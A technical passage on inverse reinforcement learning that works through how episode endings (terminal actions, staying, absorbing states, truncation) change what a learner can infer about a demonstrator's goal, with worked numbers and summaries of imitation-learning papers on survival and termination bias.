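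The reward for the farther goal now matters too. Ending anywhere else is always worth 0, so the more she wants the bedroom, the less likely she is to end at the cup. Without the terminal action, raising that reward from 10 to 1,000 changed nothing.

This fixed point of comparison also lets the learner recover the Q* values, not only the differences between them. If the learner knows that ending in the wrong place is worth 0, it can add the difference to 0 to get any other action's value in the same place. At cell 3, a woman who wants the bedroom steps right about 1,100 times as often as she ends, so the value of stepping right is the natural logarithm of 1,100, or about 7. In practice, a learner would need thousands of recordings to measure how rarely she ends there.

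### Walking on is evidence too

If the woman steps from cell 3 to cell 4 without ending, that is evidence that she wants the bedroom. The step has probability 0.880 if she wants the bedroom and 0.107 if she wants the cup, a ratio of about 8. Most of this ratio comes from her not ending at cell 3, which is 4.7 times as probable if she wants the bedroom. The rest comes from her going right instead of left once she has decided to move.

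In the earlier version of the example, the episode ended automatically when she reached her goal, so the same step proved that she wanted the bedroom. Now a woman who wants the cup can overshoot it by mistake, so the step is strong evidence but not proof. The evidence grows quickly as she walks on. By the time she reaches cell 6, her walk is about 440 times as probable if she wants the bedroom as if she wants the cup, and if she ends the episode there, the ratio rises to about 430,000.

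With the terminal action, her behaviour can support either goal, whereas before it could support only the bedroom. But a learner may treat her failure to end the task as evidence only if it knows that she could have ended it. If nobody told her about the button, her walking past cell 3 without pressing it is not evidence about her goal.

### Three ways to record the same ending

The demonstrator can mark the end of the task with a separate action or by staying where she is. Alternatively, the learner can add an *absorbing state*, which an agent never leaves after entering.

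| Encoding | The recording from cell 3 onwards | What the learning algorithm must change |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal action | End | Add an action, and let the reward depend on the action as well as the place |
| Staying at the goal | Stay, stay, stay and so on | Add an action for standing still, keep recording after arrival, and make waiting cheap only at the goal |
| Absorbing state | An extra state, repeated | Add a state and the transitions into it, fix its reward, and let the set of final states depend on the goal |

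The terminal action needs the smallest change to the recording, but it doesn't work with a reward that depends only on the place. If the learner attached the 10 to being at cell 3, the woman could collect it repeatedly by stepping off the cell and back on. Each time she would gain 10 and lose 2, so she would have no reason to end. The learner therefore has to attach the 10 to taking the action "end" at cell 3.

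Staying reveals her goal gradually. Suppose there is no payment of 10 and every time step costs 1, whether she moves or waits, except that waiting at her goal is free. The first three steps are again exactly tied. At cell 3, she stays with probability 0.787 if she wants the cup and 0.245 if she wants the bedroom, so each time step she stays multiplies the odds in favor of the cup by 3.2. Six such steps multiply them by about 1,100, roughly as much as a single "end" does. A short stay is weak evidence because a woman on her way to the bedroom loses little by pausing briefly.

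This encoding suits recordings of people who don't know that a learner is watching, since they won't know to press a button when they finish but will come to rest. Its main practical requirement, which is easy to overlook, is that the camera keeps running after they stop and that nobody trims the idle footage.

Snoswell and colleagues describe the third encoding in detail, though they introduced it for a different reason. When recordings differ in length, the running time of the exact calculations in maximum-entropy IRL grows with the square of the longest recording's length. To avoid this, they add an auxiliary action and an auxiliary state, which no episode starts in and no action leads out of. The agent enters this state when it takes the auxiliary action anywhere, or any action in a terminal state. A recording that stops after two states can then continue in the auxiliary state until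 it is as long as the others, and the running time grows only in proportion to the length.

The auxiliary action is in effect a terminal action that leads to the auxiliary state. But Snoswell and colleagues set the rewards so that this padding doesn't affect what the algorithm learns and only marks where each recording stopped. Whether the stop counts as evidence depends on whether the learner treats the recording as a complete trajectory or as the beginning of a longer one.

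This choice makes a large difference in the maximum-entropy model. When the learner adds up the probabilities of all walks that begin with three steps to the right, the total is 0.590 whether the woman wants the cup or the bedroom. Suppose instead that she may stop anywhere without penalty, that stopping at her goal gives a reward of 10, and that the recording is her complete walk. Its total reward is then 7 if she wants the cup and −3 if she wants the bedroom. After normalising over walks of any length, the recording has probability 0.589 if she wants the cup and 0.0003 if she wants the bedroom, a ratio of about 1,900.

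Snoswell and colleagues also take the terminal states as known. When one path contains the other, the terminal states are part of what the learner is trying to find out. Cell 3 is terminal if she wants the cup, but she has to be able to pass through it if she wants the bedroom. A learner that uses this encoding for the line therefore needs a different set of terminal states for each candidate goal.

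### How an algorithm can lose the ending

Many algorithms never look at a trajectory as a whole. They count which actions the demonstrator took in which states and look for a reward that leads to the same counts. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard maximum-entropy version of this method. For a reward with one entry per state-action pair, the gradient of their loss is

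$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[\mu_\tau] - \mu_{\mathcal{D}} .$$

Here μ_τ is a list with a 1 for every state-action pair that the trajectory τ visits and a 0 for every other pair. The first term is the average of this list under the policy that fits the current reward, and μ_D is its average over the demonstrations. Reducing the loss raises the reward of pairs the demonstrator visits more often than the policy, and lowers the reward of pairs she visits less often. Learning is complete when the two averages are equal.

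The walk to the cup contains three such pairs: right at cell 0, right at cell 1 and right at cell 2. She reaches cell 3, but the list has no entry for it because, without a terminal action, she takes no recorded action there. Suppose she makes no mistakes and the learner compares three steps of her behaviour with three steps of the policy. A reward for the cup and a reward for the bedroom both produce exactly these three pairs. The gradient is zero for both, so an algorithm that started from the wrong reward would keep it.

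With a terminal action, the list has a fourth entry, "end at cell 3". This entry is 1 for the demonstrations and for a policy for the cup, but 0 for a policy for the bedroom, so the algorithm will raise the reward for ending at cell 3.

Letting the policy run for longer than the recording doesn't solve the problem. A policy for the bedroom would then visit cells 4 and 5, which aren't in the demonstrations, and this would count against the bedroom as the goal. But a policy for the cup that can't end must also spend its remaining steps somewhere, perhaps going back and forth around cell 3, and those steps aren't in the demonstrations either. The algorithm would treat missing footage as evidence that the woman avoids certain places.

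A learner that knows how the cells connect can still work out from the list where the recording stopped, because the woman enters cell 3 once and never leaves it. The entry for "end" shows whether she chose to stop there or the camera's battery ran out, which the list alone doesn't show.

Counting can also weaken the evidence from staying. Xu and colleagues define the list by whether a trajectory visits a pair at all. Taken literally, this definition gives ten time steps of standing at the cup the same weight as one. An algorithm that counted only places and ignored actions would get no evidence from staying, because a woman who stands at cell 3 and a woman who walks through it have both visited cell 3.

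### When every step earns a little more

Letting the demonstrator end the episode also means that adding a constant to every step's reward can change her best behaviour, even in tasks that would otherwise run for a fixed time. The same thing happened in the flat, where arriving at the cup ended the episode.

The table shows the best behaviour on the line when the reward of each step changes by a constant. The reward for ending at the goal is still 10.

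| Constant | Reward per step | If she wants the cup | If she wants the bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | Walks to cell 3 and ends | Ends at once, at cell 0 |
| 0 | −1 | Walks to cell 3 and ends | Walks to cell 6 and ends |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | Walks to cell 3 and ends | Walks to cell 6 and ends |
| +2 | +1 | Never ends | Never ends |

At +2, the woman gains 1 from every step. Even at her goal, she does better to walk away and come back before ending, and the same is true each time she returns. With no discounting, she can postpone the ending forever and collect unlimited reward. At −1, she would lose 12 on the trip to the bedroom and gain 10 for reaching it, so she is better off not setting out.

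This partly helps a learner. If the goal gives a reward of 10 and an optimal demonstrator walks from cell 0 to cell 6 and ends there, the constant must lie between −2/3 and +1. With a larger constant she would have kept walking, and with a smaller one she would not have started. Potential shaping also becomes less of a problem. A shaped reward subtracts a cell's potential when she ends there, so if the learner knows that ending at a certain cell gives a reward of 0, that cell's potential must be 0.

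But an error in the constant can now make the robot fail at the task. A robot that learned the right goal but added 2 to the reward for every step would carry the cup around forever, and one that subtracted 1 would not take it to the bedroom. Some algorithms introduce such an offset through the form of reward they use, a problem called reward bias.

A designer can make the constant harmless again by continuing to add it to the reward in the absorbing state until a fixed time. The learner then can't infer the constant, but doesn't need to.

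### Simulated houses without a stop action

A terminal action would have suited the experiments of Xu and colleagues, which used the simulated houses and tasks of Fu and colleagues. In those tasks, going to the cup is the first part of moving it to the bed. The agent has no action for ending a task, and the environment determines when it is done.

Xu and colleagues changed the tasks only by starting each episode with a 30-step random walk, because an agent that always started in the same place could succeed by memorising the demonstrations. The learner sees five demonstrations of each task, and an episode lasts at most 40 steps.

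Random starting points would resolve the ambiguity on the line, because a woman who starts at cell 4 goes left if she wants the cup and right if she wants the bedroom. Random starting points help much less in the houses, because an agent that has to move the cup must go to the cup first, wherever it starts. The two paths separate only when the agent reaches the cup and either picks it up or doesn't.

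Picking up the cup is a visible action, so a complete recording of the moving task shows that the agent wants more than to be at the cup. A recording of "go to the cup" has no distinctive last action, because the interact action has no effect in these tasks. The recording just stops, and the learner has to infer what the ending means. If the agent had an action for ending the task, the two recordings would differ once it reached the cup, because the "go to the cup" recording would continue with "end" and the moving recording with "interact".

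For the action to help the learner of Fu and colleagues, their reward network would also have needed it as an input. The network computes a reward from the images and the command alone, so it would assign the same reward to ending beside the cup as to walking past it.

Xu and colleagues start from the problem that a few demonstrations rarely determine a reward when a flexible neural network represents it. They discuss this ambiguity in general terms and do not mention the case in which one task's path contains another's. To reduce it, they use experience with related tasks to give the learner prior knowledge about likely rewards.

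The design of their other test environment, *SpriteWorld*, largely avoids containment. The environment is a grid with three objects, one of which is the goal. The agent treats the other two as obstacles, with a penalty of 8 for entering their cells, compared with 1 for dirt and 2 for grass. An efficient path to one object therefore normally goes around the others. If the agent walks onto an object's cell, that object is almost certainly the goal, even if the recording stops there. This works well in a test environment, but a woman who wants to take a cup from a table to her bedroom has to approach the table rather than avoid it.

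### Stop actions in navigation and robotics

Stop actions are common in navigation research, where an agent often has to declare that it has arrived. In *Communicative Learning with Natural Gestures for Embodied Navigation Agents with Human-in-the-Scene*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find an object in a simulated room with the help of a person's gestures. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees in either direction, or stop. It succeeds only if it stops within 1.5 metres of the object with the object in view, so passing close to it by chance is not enough.

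Designers use this rule to score an agent whose goal they already know, but it also produces the kind of recording an IRL learner needs. How much a stop reveals depends on the penalty for stopping in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues' agent gets a reward of 1 for success, loses 0.001 per time step and loses 0.01 for a wrong stop. During training, it can stop any number of times and continue after a wrong stop. In testing, the researchers measured success with a limit of one, two or three stops.

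A stop is less informative if the demonstrator can continue after a wrong one. Suppose that a wrong "end" on the line reduces the woman's reward by 1 and lets her carry on. If she wants the bedroom, ending at cell 3 now has a value of 6 instead of 0, and she ends there with probability 0.245. The ratio in favour of the cup falls from about 1,000 to 3.2, the same as for a single time step of standing still. A learner learns the most from a terminal action when it is final, or when the demonstrator has another good reason not to use it carelessly.

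A robot that learns to stop by imitation can run into a different difficulty. In *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance*, Lee, Mahmudova and Desingh (2025) taught a four-legged robot to position itself precisely in front of a chair, ready to handle objects. At each time step, the robot chooses whether to move forward or back, whether to move left or right, and whether to turn. It has no separate stop action, and the run ends when it chooses not to move or turn for two time steps in a row. This is the shortest form of the staying encoding. With the costs used for staying on the line, two such time steps would give a ratio of about 10.

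The policies that Lee and colleagues trained did not reliably stop the robot when it reached the right place, and it often drifted past its goal. The researchers blame noise in the 715 demonstrations. A program generated these and ended each one when the robot was within 20 centimetres and 6 degrees of the target. The robot can't adjust its position more finely than that, so the demonstrations end in slightly different places.

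Their training set may have contributed. Each example contains the robot's current view, the action it took, and a later view from the same demonstration, which serves as the goal. One long walk therefore supplies examples for many nearer goals along the way. But the goal always comes later than the current view, and the robot kept going when it reached these intermediate points in the demonstration. So the examples show the policy how to approach a nearer goal but almost never how to stop at one.

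Lee and colleagues solved the problem with a fixed rule. It compares the chair's outline in the current view with its outline in the goal view, and stops the robot when the two overlap enough and their centres are less than 25 pixels apart. They describe the rule as essential for turning successful navigation into a completed task. It works because the robot has a picture of its goal, which a learner still trying to find out what the goal is does not have.

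Scattered stopping points would be less of a problem for a learner that has to distinguish the cup from the bedroom. An error of 20 centimetres matters when two candidate goals are next to each other on a table, but not when they are in different rooms.

### "Visit 3, then 6"

A terminal action separates goals whose paths end in different places, but it can't separate goals that share both the path and the ending. Suppose the woman's task is to visit cell 3, perhaps to check something on the table, and then go to cell 6, while another woman just wants to go to cell 6. Both walk the same path from cell 0 and end at cell 6.

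To represent the first task, the learner has to record in the state whether she has visited cell 3. Ending at cell 6 then gives a reward of 10 only if she has. But anyone who starts at cell 0 must pass through cell 3 to reach cell 6, so she always meets this condition. Every Q* value along the way is therefore the same for both tasks. The six steps and the terminal action have a probability of 0.358 under either task. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the terminal action shows that she has finished but not whether the task required visiting cell 3.

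If a woman started at cell 4, her route would show whether she needed to visit cell 3, because she would have to turn back to reach it. In open surroundings, the route can also show whether someone needs to stop somewhere on the way to a goal. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this with tasks in which an agent must touch coloured balls in a certain order, such as red or green first and then blue. Someone who only wanted the blue ball could normally go straight to it, so a detour is evidence for the longer task.

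Even with this evidence, the existing IRL methods in the comparison did not recover the order. They learned enough to earn the partial reward for reaching the final location and then stopped improving. The paper's own method also learns a finite-state machine, which tracks which parts of the task the agent has completed. It found the optimal reward in every task except the hardest, which combined a choice, an order and a possible cancellation. There it did worse than the existing methods, and the paper suggests it had learned the wrong machine, since the correct one has seven states.

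The memory helped with the balls because the demonstrations contained the order, which the older methods could not represent. On the line, even a perfect memory would not resolve the ambiguity between the goals.

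## When the end of a demonstration does not mean that the goal was reached

A woman who ends the episode at cell 3 leaves a record that is about 1,000 times as probable if she wants the cup as if she wants the bedroom. That figure assumes she chose to end it, but recordings also stop because a battery dies, a time limit expires, something goes wrong or an editor cuts the file. A learner that treats every stop as her choice will sometimes be very confident about the wrong goal.

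### Why recordings stop

| Reason for the stop | Who or what decides | Evidence from a stop at cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| She ends the task | The demonstrator | Strong evidence for the cup |
| Time limit or dead battery | The equipment | Almost none |
| Failure, such as a fall | An accident | Almost none, unless the accident is likelier under one goal |
| Interruption | A supervisor | Evidence about what the supervisor wants |
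| Cutting into segments | An editor | Evidence about where the editor sees a boundary |

*Truncation* means that a recording ended for a reason other than the demonstrator's choice. Statisticians call this problem right censoring, where an observer knows that an event had not happened by a certain time but not whether it happened later. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), a paper on robots that must reach goals without failing, applies the term to time limits. It counts a run as survived if the run reaches the limit without an observed failure, and lists a proper correction as future work.

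An interruption can be evidence that the goal is not where the recording stops. Suppose a robot walks from cell 0 to cell 4 and its supervisor presses the emergency stop. A learner that treats the stop as a completed demonstration would infer a goal at cell 4, but the supervisor probably stopped the robot because it should not have gone past the cup. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that only one behaviour avoids all interventions if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, but many do if she only prevents one particular mistake. In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground, and a policy trained only to avoid interventions learns to stay away from the ground altogether.

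Cutting a recording into segments is more misleading than a dead battery, because the cuts are not random. An editor who divides walks to the bedroom into "fetch the cup" and "carry it to the bedroom" will cut every one of them at cell 3. Each first segment then looks like a complete walk to the cup, so a learner that doesn't account for the cuts assigns more probability to the wrong goal with every recording.

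We can ignore a time limit when interpreting a demonstrator's steps only if she doesn't know about it. If she knows that she has only three steps and can't reach the bedroom in that time, then an optimal demonstrator who wanted the bedroom wouldn't start walking. Her walk to the cup would then be evidence that she wants the cup, even if we don't count the end of the demonstration as evidence.

### A camera that sometimes cuts out

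Suppose that at each step there is a 5% chance that the camera cuts out before the woman acts, and that the resulting file looks the same as if she had ended the episode. The recording can now stop at cell 3 in two ways. Either the camera cuts out there, or it keeps running and she chooses to end. The ratio between the probabilities of a stop at cell 3 under the two goals is

$$\frac{0.05+0.95\times 0.787}{0.05+0.95\times 0.0008}=\frac{0.798}{0.0508}\approx 15.7 .$$

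The three steps before the stop contribute a factor of 1.02, as they did without the faulty camera, so the whole record favours the cup by about 16 to 1. The camera also has to keep working through those three steps, but the probability of this is the same under both goals, so it cancels.

Nearly all of the loss comes from the denominator. A stop at cell 3 was always likely if she wanted the cup, so the faulty camera barely changes that probability. If she wanted the bedroom, stopping there used to require a very serious mistake, and the faulty camera makes the stop 63 times as likely.

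| Chance of a cut-off at each step | Evidence for the cup | Probability of the cup, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 450 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 75 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 5% | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 20% | 4.2 to 1 | 80.9% |

Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cut-off removes more than half of the evidence, and a better demonstrator can't make up for this. An optimal demonstrator's stop at cell 3 ruled out the bedroom when there were no cut-offs, but with a 5% chance of a cut-off it favours the cup by only 20 to 1 (1 divided by 0.05).

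If the learner started with even odds, 94% may still be high enough to act on. But the prior matters more than it would if the ending were reliable. A learner that started with 80% probability on the bedroom ends up with 80% on the cup, whereas a reliable ending would have taken it to 99.6%.

The serious errors occur when the learner doesn't allow for cut-offs at all. If the woman wants the bedroom and makes no mistakes, the camera cuts out before she ends the episode in 30% of her recordings, and exactly at the cup in about 4%. In each recording that cuts out at the cup, a learner that assumes she chose to stop would assign a probability of 99.9% to the cup being her goal. When the camera cuts out at cell 4 or 5, the same learner would look for a goal there.

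Repeated recordings help again if the cut-offs are independent. Three recordings that all stop at cell 3 favour the cup by about 4,200 to 1, because a faulty camera would rarely fail in the same place three times. But if the camera can store only three steps, every recording stops at cell 3 whatever she wants, and a hundred recordings provide hardly more evidence than one.

### What restores the evidence

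The simplest fix is to label each recording to show whether she ended the episode or the camera cut out. If the label is always right, a recording marked "ended" again favours the cup by about 1,000 to 1, and one marked "cut off" leaves the goals almost tied, at 1.02 to 1. The cut-off recordings then no longer weaken the evidence from the others. If one in ten cut-off recordings is wrongly labelled "ended", the ratio for recordings with that label falls to about 130 to 1.

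Sometimes the learner can work out the label. A limit of 40 steps can't explain a recording that stops after three. If the camera keeps running, it also shows whether she stays at the table. A break in the middle of a recording does less harm than one at the end, because the later steps narrow down what happened during the break. If the signal drops out at cell 3 and returns at cell 5, the learner knows that she continued past cell 3. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) handles such breaks in GPS recordings of trips, where the signal comes and goes. It computes the likelihood of the incomplete trajectories directly by solving systems of linear equations, and the number of systems doesn't grow with the number of gaps.

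A learner that watches a demonstration live cannot use the ending as evidence until it happens. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this setting, in which the learner updates its reward during the demonstration, using only the part it has seen so far. When the woman has just reached the cup, such a learner should treat the recording as truncated at the present moment and wait for her next action.

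Ordinary reinforcement learning needs the same label. Many algorithms estimate the value of a step as its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. If the episode ends there, the second part is zero. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the second part should stay if a time limit has only interrupted the episode. They tested this in a small grid with a reward of 50 for reaching a goal in one corner and 20 for reaching a goal in the opposite corner. Every move gave a reward of −1, and training episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a real ending learned to head for the closest goal, even when the other was worth more. When the second part was kept, the agent learned to head for the more valuable goal from everywhere in the grid. So confusing the two kinds of ending favours nearer goals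 here too, although this agent is choosing its own behaviour, not interpreting someone else's.

### Endings and the sign of a learned reward

Even when the labels are right, endings can distort the reward that an algorithm learns. This problem is best known from adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier called the *discriminator* learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the robot's, and the robot earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the demonstrator, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and another is log D, which is always negative.

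When an episode ends, the robot stops collecting reward, which amounts to moving it to an absorbing state with a reward of zero forever. That zero follows from adding up rewards only until the last step, and no one chooses it deliberately. Whether it is good or bad for the robot depends on the reward it would have received by continuing. If every step gives a positive reward, the robot has a reason to put off ending the episode, which is called *survival bias*. If every step gives a negative reward, the robot has a reason to end the episode as soon as it can, by whatever route, which is called *termination bias*.

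The line shows both. Suppose the episode again ends when the robot reaches cell 3, and also ends if it leaves through the front door at cell −1. The discriminator has learned that the woman steps right, so a step right gets a better reward than a step left. The table gives the total discounted reward for three ways the robot could behave, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Learned reward | Walk to the cup | Pace between cells 1 and 2 forever | Leave by the front door |
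|---|---|---|---|
| Right +1, left 0 | 2.71 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Right −0.7, left −1.5 | −1.90 | −10.41 | −1.50 |
| Right +1, left −1 | 2.71 | 1.47 | −1 |

In every row, the reward gives a higher value to the woman's action than to the alternative. Yet with the first reward, the robot never arrives, because each step back, which earns nothing, lets it repeat a step that earns 1. With the second, it walks out of the flat, because one bad step loses less reward than three good ones. Only the third, which has both positive and negative values, makes the robot do what she did.

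In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) derive the general condition for the first row. If a demonstrated action earns a fixed positive reward and any other action earns nothing, pacing earns a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is greater than about 0.618. Practitioners normally set γ close to 1.

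### A learned reward for having finished

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, proposed the standard repair. Their algorithm adds an explicit absorbing state to the recordings and lets the discriminator learn a reward for it, like any other state. If this reward is x per step, the last step before the end is worth its own reward plus

$$\frac{\gamma x}{1-\gamma} .$$

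On the line, the walk to the cup is then worth 2.71 + 7.29x. A robot with the first reward in the table prefers this walk to pacing once x is above 0.42. Training should push the discriminator to set x high, because all of the woman's recordings enter the absorbing state and a pacing robot's never do. The algorithm adds the state only to recordings that end in a terminal state, so someone must already have separated endings from truncations.

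Two of their experiments show how strong the biases had been. One used *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. They replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5, so that every action earned the same positive reward. The robot had no demonstrations and could learn only from the fact that falling stopped the reward. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, which was better than a robot trained to copy the demonstrations directly.

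In the other experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, as fast as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. With the positive reward and no treatment of absorbing states, the arm failed completely. With the learned absorbing reward, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The positive reward had helped in the task of staying up but failed here, where the arm had to finish quickly, so earlier successes with it may have come more from its being positive than from the demonstrations.

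Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state can't distinguish good endings from bad ones. For example, if the front door on the line leads to the same absorbing state as the cup, leaving is worth 9x, because the robot reaches that state sooner. Once x is above 1.58, leaving is worth more than walking to the cup. The learned reward therefore has to be high enough to stop the pacing but low enough that the robot doesn't leave.

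They tested this in five small grid worlds. In *Empty* and *DoorKey*, only success ends the episode. In *GoToDoor*, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts as success. In *RedBlueDoors*, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one always ends the episode. In *DistShift*, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

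| Reward | *Empty* | *DoorKey* | *GoToDoor* | *RedBlueDoors* | *DistShift* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned absorbing reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Both signs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The 0.26 in *GoToDoor* is what an agent would achieve by opening a door at random. This supports the objection, although the researchers wrote their own version of the algorithm for the comparison and used only three training runs per method. The always-negative reward did better than their argument suggests.

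Their preferred reward is log D − log(1 − D), which can take both signs. Their proof that it avoids both biases assumes a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for the demonstrator's action and an equal negative reward for any other. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out a weakness of this formula. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the clumsy robot, so nearly everything the robot does earns a negative reward, even though the formula allows positive ones, and the robot learns to end episodes early.

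The agent in these worlds normally has a "Done" action, which Jena and colleagues disabled to isolate the effect of the environment's own endings. The action might have removed some of the confusion, because an agent could use it to declare itself finished in front of the red door, which an agent opening the blue door would not do.

### Testing for the bias

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) included two tests for this bias in *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks. In both tests, an agent can go back and forth between two states for ten steps or move to a third, which ends the episode. The agent should keep going in *EarlyTerm+*, where every state earns +1, and end the episode at once in *EarlyTerm−*, where every state earns −1.

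Two implementations of the same adversarial algorithm matched the expert on *EarlyTerm+* and did worse than random on *EarlyTerm−*. A third implementation did the opposite. So a published comparison between two algorithms on a variable-length task may only reflect which sign each programmer happened to choose for the reward.

Learning from human preferences, in which the learner sees pairs of trajectories and is told which is better, was also affected. The tested implementation compared segments of equal length and didn't account for episodes that end early. In these two tasks, all such segments earn the same reward, so the learner got no information from the comparisons. It kept whatever reward function it started with, and its performance ranged from random to expert.

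The problem still arises in recent work. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) use a reward learned from demonstrations to improve a large pretrained robot policy. Their method reached a success rate of at least 90% on five of six simulated manipulation tasks. With a positive learned reward, the robot can learn to prolong the episode and never finish the task, so they deliberately add a constant, as in the line example, to make the reward always negative. This shift suits tasks that a robot should finish quickly and in which an episode ends only on success.

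### Information from the demonstrator or from the designer

The developers of imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, go further and advise against episodes of variable length. They object that someone has to design the rule that ends an episode, and that this rule reveals information about the reward. In *CartPole*, a standard test, an agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls, so any reward that is always positive solves the task. In *MountainCar*, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any reward that is always negative works. The learner only has to get "a single bit" right, the sign of the reward, so success on these tests is little evidence of how it would cope with a task that has no such rule.

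The library's developers think the learned absorbing reward doesn't solve this problem. It removes the advantage of algorithms whose reward happens to have the right sign, but only by letting all algorithms exploit the leak equally. By default, the library therefore raises an error when a user tries to train adversarial or preference-based algorithms on episodes of variable length. The developers allow some exceptions, such as a robot that is learning to solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over, because that rule reveals little about how to solve the cube.

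Terminal actions also make the length of an episode informative, but this is not an argument against them, because the information comes from the woman's own choice. In the simplest version of the line, the episode ended automatically when she reached her goal. A recording that stopped at cell 3 under that rule would identify the cup immediately, but only because whoever programmed the rule already knew what she wanted. If the rule ended everyone's episode at cell 3, women on their way to the bedroom would stop there too, so the stop would be no evidence of her goal. With a terminal action, she could have ended the episode at any cell and chose cell 3, so a learner should use the stop as evidence of her goal.

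A benchmark can still be misleading if its demonstrations end in ways that real users' would not. For example, a learner tested on people who always press "done" may do badly with people who leave without pressing it.

The developers' advice also allows her choice to be recorded. Every recording can last exactly twenty time steps. After she presses "done", the remaining steps are spent in an absorbing state. If she has no such button, she spends them standing at the table. The learner then can't infer anything from the recording's length, but it can still see where she finished.

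### Labelling the ends of robot recordings

The robotics paper *Echo* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) applies these distinctions to a collection of mixed recordings. It starts from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, planned 60 at a time. *Echo* separates stopping from succeeding by adding two numbers to each movement. One is a stop signal, which should be high when the robot ought to stop, and the other is a failure signal. A high stop signal with a low failure signal means success, and two high signals mean a failure the robot can't recover from.

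Near the end of a recording, part of the 60-step plan extends beyond the last recorded movement. The researchers use these empty positions to label the stop signal without extra annotation, but only where the end of the recording justifies it.

| Recording | Why it ends | Target for the stop signal after the end |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstration | The task is complete | 1 |
| Failed attempt | The robot can't recover | 1 |
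| Segment before a human takes over | The operator intervenes | 0, because the task continues |
| Recovery by the operator | A small correction or the whole task is complete | None |

In the last row, an operator who has taken over may hand back control after straightening the gripper, or may finish the whole job. The end of the segment doesn't show which happened, so the researchers don't use it to train the stop signal. They don't use it to train movements either, because a robot that learned to hold still at the end of every correction might stop too soon. Training used recovery segments as often as successful demonstrations, so labeling these endings wrongly would have affected a large part of the data.

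*Echo* compares its model with and without the two signals on five real tasks, with 30 trials each and a score out of 10.

| Task | Without signals | *Echo* |
|---|---|---|
| Put a flower in a vase | 5.67 | 8.33 |
| Get a capsule from a toy machine | 8.40 | 8.57 |
| Put a pen in a holder | 6.87 | 8.60 |
| Put a hawthorn fruit on a skewer | 4.33 | 5.33 |
| Open a drawer | 5.40 | 7.90 |

The gains were largest in unfamiliar positions. On the vase task, the score rose from 2.0 to 8.0 in unfamiliar positions but fell slightly, from 9.3 to 8.7, in familiar ones. In simulation, success rose only from 32.7% to 34.8% across 4,500 trials per model.

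*Echo* was more likely to miss the end of a task than to declare it too early, which is usually the better error for a robot that shouldn't abandon a job halfway. It correctly identified more than 99% of the moments when a task was still going on, but only 66% to 79% of those after a success. Given three seconds, it identified at least 90% of the successes in every task.

These results don't show how much the treatment of recovery segments contributed. The researchers tested the effect of removing other parts of the design, such as the influence of the signals on the movements, but they didn't test labelling the recovery segments differently. They also counted any trial still unfinished after five minutes as a failure. That is reasonable for scoring a robot whose task is known, but a learner trying to infer the task from the same recording would also need data showing that the time limit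 had ended the trial.

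## The second answer: prior knowledge about goals

When a recording has no reliable ending, the learner can still use prior knowledge about people's goals. If people in a household nearly always take the cups they pick up to the bedroom, a woman carrying a cup was probably going to the bedroom, even if the recording stops when she is at the table. The prior in Bayes' rule represents this kind of knowledge.

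People seem to depend on prior knowledge about goals. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* points out that a single action can change what an observer thinks somebody wants, and that prior beliefs constrain that inference. Xu and colleagues attribute this ability to the expectations people build up over many years about how others do similar tasks.

### Nine to one for the bedroom

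Suppose the learner's prior gives the bedroom nine times the probability of the cup. After a recording, the odds for the cup are the likelihood ratio divided by nine.

If the recording shows three steps to cell 3 and no ending, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the bedroom is the goal stays at 90%. If the woman clearly ends the episode there, the ratio is about 1,000 and the probability that the cup is the goal rises to 99%. If a camera fault could also have ended the recording, with a 5% chance at each step, the ratio is 16 and the cup's probability rises to only 64%.

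The table gives the probability of the cup for this prior and three others.

| Prior probability of the bedroom | No ending observed | Ending that may be a cut-off | Clean ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 14% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 50% |

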